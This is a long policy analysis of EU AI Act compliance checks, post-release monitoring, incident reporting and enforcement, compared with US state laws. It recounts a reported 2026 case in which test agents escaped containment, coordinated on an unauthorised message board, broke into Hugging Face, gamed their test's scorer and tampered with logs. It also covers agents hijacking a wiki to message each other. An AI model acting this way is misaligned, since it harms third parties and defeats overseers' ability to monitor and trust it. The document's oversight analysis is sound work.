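All eight setups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human label was different, so agreement between setups didn't prove that they were right. Leaving out the questions on which the setups disagreed raised one setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. A rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the setup. A company could therefore make its system look better, or its human oversight look more thorough, through choices that seem purely technical.

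Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services. The documents generally call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Besides the score, a checker should ask which setups the company tried, which cases it left out and why.

### Checks that run with every update

Companies can build some compliance checks into the software that tests and releases each new version of a system. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) translates the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Each check produces a record that includes the relevant article of the Act.

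The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which a computer can't test for. Paul and Nandy therefore make the company declare a number and explain it. The required pass rate is the higher of two figures: a minimum based on the state of the art, and the rate in the company's own documentation minus a permitted drop. Suppose a company documents that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, the permitted drop is 3 percentage points, and the minimum is 90%. The chatbot must then resist at least 92%, so a version that resists 91% fails. The software can't show that 3 points is the right allowance, but an auditor can see the figure and dispute it.

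Paul and Nandy tested the checks on an advice chatbot and a program that writes marketing text. Experts who audited the same systems by hand had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the other program, and the automated checks found all twelve. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures the software had flagged.

One of those problems shows why frequent checks matter. The company rebuilt the chatbot's collection of reference documents every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, and nobody reassessed the system. The model hadn't changed, so in Paul and Nandy's reading the Act wouldn't have required a new conformity assessment. Their software detected the change in the documents and flagged the need for one. Still, twelve problems in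 two systems are a small sample, and both the software and the manual audit depend on an interpretation of the Act that no court has tested.

Other tools check what companies write about themselves. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) present a tool that looks for gaps in answers to compliance questionnaires. They tested it on 41 items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. On a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.831 and the best alternative scored 0.533. Fixed rules, such as comparing how long a company says it keeps its logs with the Act's six-month minimum, settled 68% of the cases without error. A language model handled the ambiguous answers.

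This tool can detect that a company has no written limit for accuracy or that its answers contradict each other, but not that the company has described a test it never ran. Detecting that requires comparing the answers with the system's own records, as Paul and Nandy's software does for part of the Act.

Their software leaves out the quality management system, the conformity assessment procedure and registration, and it assumes that the company has already decided correctly whether its system is high-risk. Filling in a registration form should be easy to automate, but deciding whether a program "materially influences" a hiring decision is a legal judgement that depends on how recruiters use the score. Quality management is hard to automate for a similar reason. A program can confirm that a manager signed the declaration of conformity, but someone has to talk to the staff to find out whether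 that manager had the authority to refuse.

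## Monitoring after release and reporting of incidents

Larch, the fictional general-purpose model, passed its tests before release. Customers will now try things no tester thought of, and businesses will connect it to software its provider has never seen. Providers that sign the Code of Practice therefore commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

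### How a provider learns of a problem

The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists eleven methods as examples. Some rely on outsiders to report problems, for example through feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels or bug bounties, which pay people who find and report flaws. The provider can also analyse logs of requests and answers in ways that protect users' privacy, read the model's hidden reasoning, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. To find serious incidents, it must also review sources such as police reports, the news, research papers and incident databases.

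OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in a database of published AI cases. It classes the July break-in at Hugging Face as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack. The entry is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Providers can use such a database to learn from their competitors' accidents, but it doesn't include problems that nobody has noticed.

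Usage logs can reveal problems after release, but their volume makes those problems hard to find. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with an AI model, and ten of them involve a serious attack. The provider's software flags 90% of attacks and only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Each day, the software produces nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If one person can check 200 alerts a day, the provider needs about 50 people to find the nine real attacks. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that, when reading models' written reasoning, being able to spot bad behaviour in one record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions.

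### From an alert to a final report

Suppose one alert suggests that an agent running on Larch has broken into another company's network. Staff have to find out what happened, whether Larch contributed to it, and whether the Code lists that kind of harm. They need only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement.

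| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a security breach, probably because a breach can spread while the company investigates and because a model's role in a death is harder to establish.

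The first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role, and what the provider has done or recommends that the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause, along with any related patterns such as near misses. The provider keeps its records for at least five years. The Code allows first reports to be late only in exceptional circumstances.

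These deadlines come from the voluntary Code. The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay", so a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### One incident under three sets of rules

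The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The law firm notes that companies have widely criticised these terms as vague. The definition doesn't mention cyberattacks as such, although the Code's deadlines do.

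California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident)
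- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

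New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Legislators have since amended it to follow California's definitions closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Suppose a delivery company tells an agent running on Larch to find a missing record. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to get it, and repairs cost €3 million. Larch's provider, which is large enough to fall under all three sets of rules, learns of this on Monday 1 March 2027.

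| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt | Report by 6 March | No report | No report |
| The break-in also disables patient records, and a patient dies | Report by 6 March, or by 3 March if this counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report by 16 March | Report by 4 March |

If nobody is hurt, the provider must still send the AI Office an update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June. It doesn't have to report to either state, because the damage is far below $1 billion and the agent deceived the hospital rather than its own developer. If the patient dies, the incident becomes reportable in both states, since an agent that breaks into a hospital against its developer's wishes plausibly counts as lost control. American officials would therefore receive reports of the worst accidents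 but few of the smaller ones that might have served as warnings.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of these procedures. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and the 16 July disclosure is from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
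|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
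| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The victim detected the attack and disclosed it publicly three days before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI had already received several warnings. Its tools raised alerts and its staff looked into them, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

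The Code's reporting deadlines start when a company knows that its model was involved in a serious incident, so a company that misreads a warning in May has not missed a deadline by July. By OpenAI's dates, the five days allowed for reporting a cybersecurity breach ran from 20 to 25 July.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public, Foo reports for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

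The officials are better placed to know what the Commission received. But OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July and announced the link the next day, so the Commission can't have had much more than a day's notice of it. Benifei's broader complaint, that the AI Office depended on the company to come forward, is valid either way.

On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three companies during hacking tests. The AI Office later requested information from both of the companies that had made disclosures.

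### An investigation with limits set by OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The 91-page report came out the same day as OpenAI's own. The investigators state that unmarked redactions removed nothing important, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also does.

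The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had shared a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that within four hours they found a cheat that worked on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

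These findings corrected the early impression of a single rogue agent. The investigation couldn't explain why people had failed to act, because OpenAI had limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. The warnings of May and June, the decision to let the test continue and OpenAI's eventual discovery of the attack all fell outside those dates, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of them. Jackson and Ford found these limits more alarming than the incident.

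EU rules would not have required a broader inquiry because, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, they don't require any independent outside investigation. The paper also notes that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. That fits SB 53's definition, since nobody was hurt and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion.

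### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's test doesn't clearly count as that, because OpenAI had meant to keep it isolated from the outside world.

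A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, says this one is a commercial product available in Europe, so OpenAI must report serious incidents involving it. Even this argument depends on when the model became available, because reports that the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch appeared only on 8 July, the day the agents got out.

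Signatories of the Code commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. OpenAI signed it, but a voluntary code can't extend the law to activities it exempts.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems the best reading. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, and the involvement of a commercial model provides a reasonable legal basis for the duty to report. But if OpenAI had tested only the prototype, Hugging Face could have suffered the same break-in and OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report it to the EU. The exemption is a poor fit for tests that can affect people outside the company, because the danger to them doesn't depend on whether the model is for sale.

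### Misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm

Two other OpenAI incidents fit the rules even less well. Over two months, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but does no concrete damage.

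OpenAI's leaders knew of the wiki incident weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson then said that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident. The Next Web's account, that a report was filed, is more specific because it cites a named official. The public can see so little of the procedure that two news outlets disagreed about whether a report existed.

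The other incident concerned RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious claim. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report. If OpenAI's description is right, it may not have had to send one. But OpenAI was judging its own conduct, and officials learned enough to question that judgement only because outsiders had investigated.

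### Channels for the public, business customers and whistleblowers

People outside a company's safety team can also alert the authorities. 高 describes three channels that the Commission has opened:

| Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Complaints about suspected violations that the AI Office alone supervises |
| Companies that build products on a general-purpose model | Complaints that the model's provider has fallen short on technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity |
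| People who work with an AI provider | Confidential reports of possible violations inside the company |

The provider of Shortlist, the invented hiring program, could use the second channel if the underlying model came without the documentation the Act requires. A rejected applicant with a complaint about Shortlist itself would usually have to go to a national authority, because the AI Office doesn't supervise most hiring software. National systems are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

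Signatories of the Code must also tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the provider or the authorities. This matters because a customer may see harm that never appears in the provider's logs. If Larch gives a clinic dangerous advice, for example, the conversation can look ordinary to the provider because the consequences appear only in the clinic's records.

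Employees have the best chance of revealing a warning that managers have dismissed. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations. The Code mentions yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation, but only as examples of a healthy attitude to risk. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The state also accepts incident reports from the public.

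These channels work only for people who know that something is wrong and believe it may be illegal. An engineer who saw odd messages between agents in May might reasonably have seen them as a technical curiosity. A good internal procedure would let that engineer report the messages without first deciding whether anything illegal had happened.

### Why companies report too little

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for information on OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents and found none. On 16 September 2026, after the wiki and RubyGems incidents had become public, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting.

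Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, but the known cases suggest that few first come to light through official reports. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, hacked companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Many of these probably weren't serious enough to trigger a legal duty to report, so they show that the legal definitions leave out a lot of useful information, not that companies broke the law.

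Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. A report can attract regulators, journalists and lawsuits, and a company that doesn't look closely at its logs may find nothing to report. The Code's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, because the AI Office can still use what it learns to open an inquiry.

METR proposes that companies systematically log misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth to find out what motives drove the model and how its training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do these investigations or at least review them. A standing log would have brought together the warnings of May, June and July. But the log alone would not have stopped the tests, so someone who reads it also needs the authority to stop them.

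Regulators could also collect reports of near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can already be grounds for updating a model report, but the incident deadlines apply only once serious harm has occurred or the company suspects it has. If every odd action by an agent required a full report, the AI Office's small safety team would have little time for anything else. A short entry for each near miss, with a full report only for serious cases, would take much less work.

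Aviation has made reporting incidents less risky for the people who do it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could offer similar protection for near misses while leaving companies liable for serious harm. Its reports would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a detailed description could easily identify the company.

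Developers have begun to share some information among themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. Competitors could learn of a new kind of escape within hours through such exchanges, but Hugging Face, regulators and the public would not. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. SB 53's reporting threshold is so high that the first summary may contain very little.

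## Enforcement: investigation, orders and fines

An incident report, a complaint or a news story can lead the AI Office to question a company. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to require answers and punish companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. No other body can enforce those rules (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Legally, the powers belong to the European Commission as a whole.

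### From a conversation to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the provider of Larch, the fictional general-purpose model, never checked whether the model could break out of its test environment. The Office can take five increasingly forceful steps.

| Step | What the AI Office can ask for | What the provider can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue (informal) | Explanations and voluntary improvements | Decline, and risk a formal request |
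| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and answers by a set date | Ask for more time, with reasons |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | Object to the outside experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | Compliance, precautions, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Offer binding commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | Payment, up to a ceiling | Answer the findings, then go to court |

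The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, a "structured dialogue" before a request for information, an evaluation or an order.

If the talks with Larch's provider fail, the AI Office sends a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. The information must be necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what the lawyer writes. If nobody replies, the Commission can send a second request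 and then fine the provider for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, though Article 101 doesn't mention a second request.

The AI Office can evaluate Larch if the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, issues a formal alert about it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Under Article 92, the Commission sets the terms of access, whereas Anthropic set its own when it voluntarily gave six METR employees similar access in October.

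The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. To judge their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have recent agreements with frontier developers. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, but it could make some of the most experienced evaluators hard to appoint. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

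If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the AI Office can ask the provider to fix its test environment or, in an extreme case, to take Larch off the market. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and then close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law.

Before opening a case, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that, at first sight, shows an infringement of the Act. These measures would therefore be harder to use against a model that looked dangerous but whose provider had followed every rule.

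Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can read the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file under a confidentiality agreement. The Commission then either closes the case or imposes a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

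The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. The five years start again whenever it requests information or access, invites the company to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings, so a slow investigation doesn't necessarily let a company avoid a fine. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### Four ways to earn the same maximum

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider can be liable for a fine if it intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

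- breaks one of the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for all four is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the official text doesn't support this. The lower figures match the Act's separate maximum, in Article 99, for misleading national authorities.

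If the maximum fine were 1% of turnover for lying and 3% for the underlying violation, a provider with a serious violation might do better to conceal it. When the maximums are equal, a provider caught lying can receive a second fine as large as the one for the violation.

The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €400 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. Below €500 million, the maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, reaching 75% for a provider with a turnover of €20 million, although every fine must be proportionate. Turnover includes sales unrelated to AI, so Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

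The Commission sets the amount of a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and must take account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. It can't yet enforce the rules for every model. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

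### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests.

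Most of the companies had to answer questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, specifically how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

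Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A company that received no request may therefore have answered informally, and the lack of a request doesn't show that officials were satisfied with its safeguards. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* points out that a request is not an accusation, since it comes before any decision to open a formal investigation.

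The Commission has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX was reporting the requests in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting that same day on models that escape their developers' control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

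On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, preliminary findings or a fine against either company.

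A case would face at least two legal problems. One is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which also left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report its incident. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. Article 55 gives the Commission's view some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.

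Timing is also a problem, because the break-ins happened before 2 August, when Article 101 began to apply. The companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct that carried no fine when it took place. The Commission could more easily punish a security weakness that lasted beyond 2 August, or a misleading answer to one of the October requests. The companies' replies may therefore matter as much legally as the break-ins.

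### How many people do the work

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different groups. The whole Office had more than 140 people before its new powers took effect. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, quotes a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen saying that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, and another report that summer put the safety team at 38. The figures of 36, 38 and over 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

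A second figure of 38 has added to the confusion. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The number probably comes from the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also delayed the high-risk rules. In a presentation published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission estimated that the extra duties in that package would take 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 could come from other teams, leaving 38. If these are the same posts, the new staff would mainly supervise AI products, such as chatbots from companies that also make the underlying model, and wouldn't double the number of people who can examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

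The best estimate for that group is therefore about 40 people. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100, and the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for all general-purpose models by 2030. Suppose an evaluation of one model takes six people three months. If half the safety unit worked only on evaluations, it could run three at a time and finish 12 in a year. That is about one for each provider the Code's drafters expected, but some providers release several models a year. Staff also have to read the model reports, incident reports and replies to requests.

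Outside experts can add to this capacity. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and can call on members of the Scientific Panel for evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that the office has also sought advice on embedded evaluations. But outside experts can't decide whether to open a case, and preparing a fine that can withstand a court challenge requires lawyers as well as engineers.

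### Countries without a regulator

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. Since August 2026, they have enforced the bans on certain practices and the rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. From December 2027, they will also enforce the high-risk rules for hiring programs like Shortlist.

Many countries were late in setting up these authorities, and most missed the deadline for naming a single point of contact. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission still warned that success would depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

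The July amendments moved part of enforcement from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In its presentation to the Council, the Commission estimated that national authorities would need 117 full-time staff in total for this work, compared with its own 53. Centralising the work also avoids a weakness of EU privacy law, whose enforcement across 27 countries has been slow and uneven.

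None of this helps an applicant whom Shortlist wrongly rejects if Shortlist's provider bought its model from another company. If the country hasn't set up a working authority, nobody would investigate the applicant's complaint, even though the applicant would have rights under the Act.

### Smaller penalties in the United States

American states can fine frontier developers too, but the amounts are far lower. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can sue.

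A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would go somewhat further. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Here is the most that a developer with an annual turnover of 50 billion, in euros or dollars, could pay for a single violation that lasts 30 days:

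| Law | Maximum |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €1.5 billion |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $7.5 million |

Daily penalties at least grow while a company delays, but under the bill the violation would have to last more than 16 years before they reached 1.5 billion.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High hacking capability. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required precautions against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous and that those precautions applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A complaint like this has no legal effect unless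 the attorney general takes it up. Proving that a company has broken its own framework can also be hard, because the company wrote the disputed wording and can explain what it meant.

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but this one gives developers some reason to expect that they might never have to pay a $1 million penalty.

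In the toughest American action against a frontier developer so far, the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The government imposed no fine, but the company lost its sales of both models until the government relented.

### When breaking the rules is cheaper

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard way to think about penalties. Someone deciding purely on cost will break a rule if the expected penalty is lower than the cost of obeying. The expected penalty is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

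Suppose testing a new model properly would cost a large provider €40 million, and the fine for skipping the tests would be €300 million. Skipping them would save the provider money on average if the chance of being fined was below 13.3% (40 divided by 300). The table gives the break-even chance for other cases, all with invented costs.

| Case | Cost of complying | Penalty | Chance of penalty needed to deter |
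|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover €50 billion, maximum EU fine | €40 million | €1.5 billion | 2.7% |
| Turnover €50 billion, a fifth of the maximum | €40 million | €300 million | 13.3% |
| Turnover €400 million, maximum EU fine | €5 million | €15 million | 33.3% |
| Large developer, one violation in California | $40 million | $1 million | Impossible |

In the California case, the developer would save $39 million even if it were certain to pay the fine. The state's law can still influence companies through publicity and the risk of repeated violations, but the fine alone is too small to have much effect.

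A company that skips required tests pays a fine only if the AI Office notices, has enough staff to pursue the case and wins in court. Suppose the chances of these are 30%, 50% and 60%. The overall chance of a fine is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%, so a €300 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of €27 million, less than the €40 million cost of testing. If the Office hired enough people to pursue 90% of the cases it noticed, the overall chance would rise to 16.2% and the expected penalty to €48.6 million. Under these assumptions, hiring more staff would make testing the cheaper choice without any change in the maximum fine.

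Delay can cost far more than testing. If a new model would earn its provider €10 million a day, waiting four weeks for evaluators to finish would cost €280 million on top of the €40 million for testing. A €300 million fine couldn't deter that provider from skipping the tests even if it were certain to be fined, and the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above 21%.

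An order under Article 93 may therefore worry a large provider more than a fine. If a company with a turnover of €50 billion earns a fifth of it in the EU from the model in question, it loses about €830 million in revenue for each month the model is off the market. The loss also begins at once, whereas a company can spend years in court before it pays a fine.

This calculation is only one influence on companies' decisions. Many employees care about safety, customers may leave after a scandal, and a company that causes an accident can face lawsuits. The calculation is most useful for finding rules that a company could profitably ignore. When regulators rely on companies to report their own incidents, a higher fine for an incident also makes concealing it more attractive. Leniency for companies that report promptly, as in aviation, would reduce that temptation.

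### Talking first or punishing early

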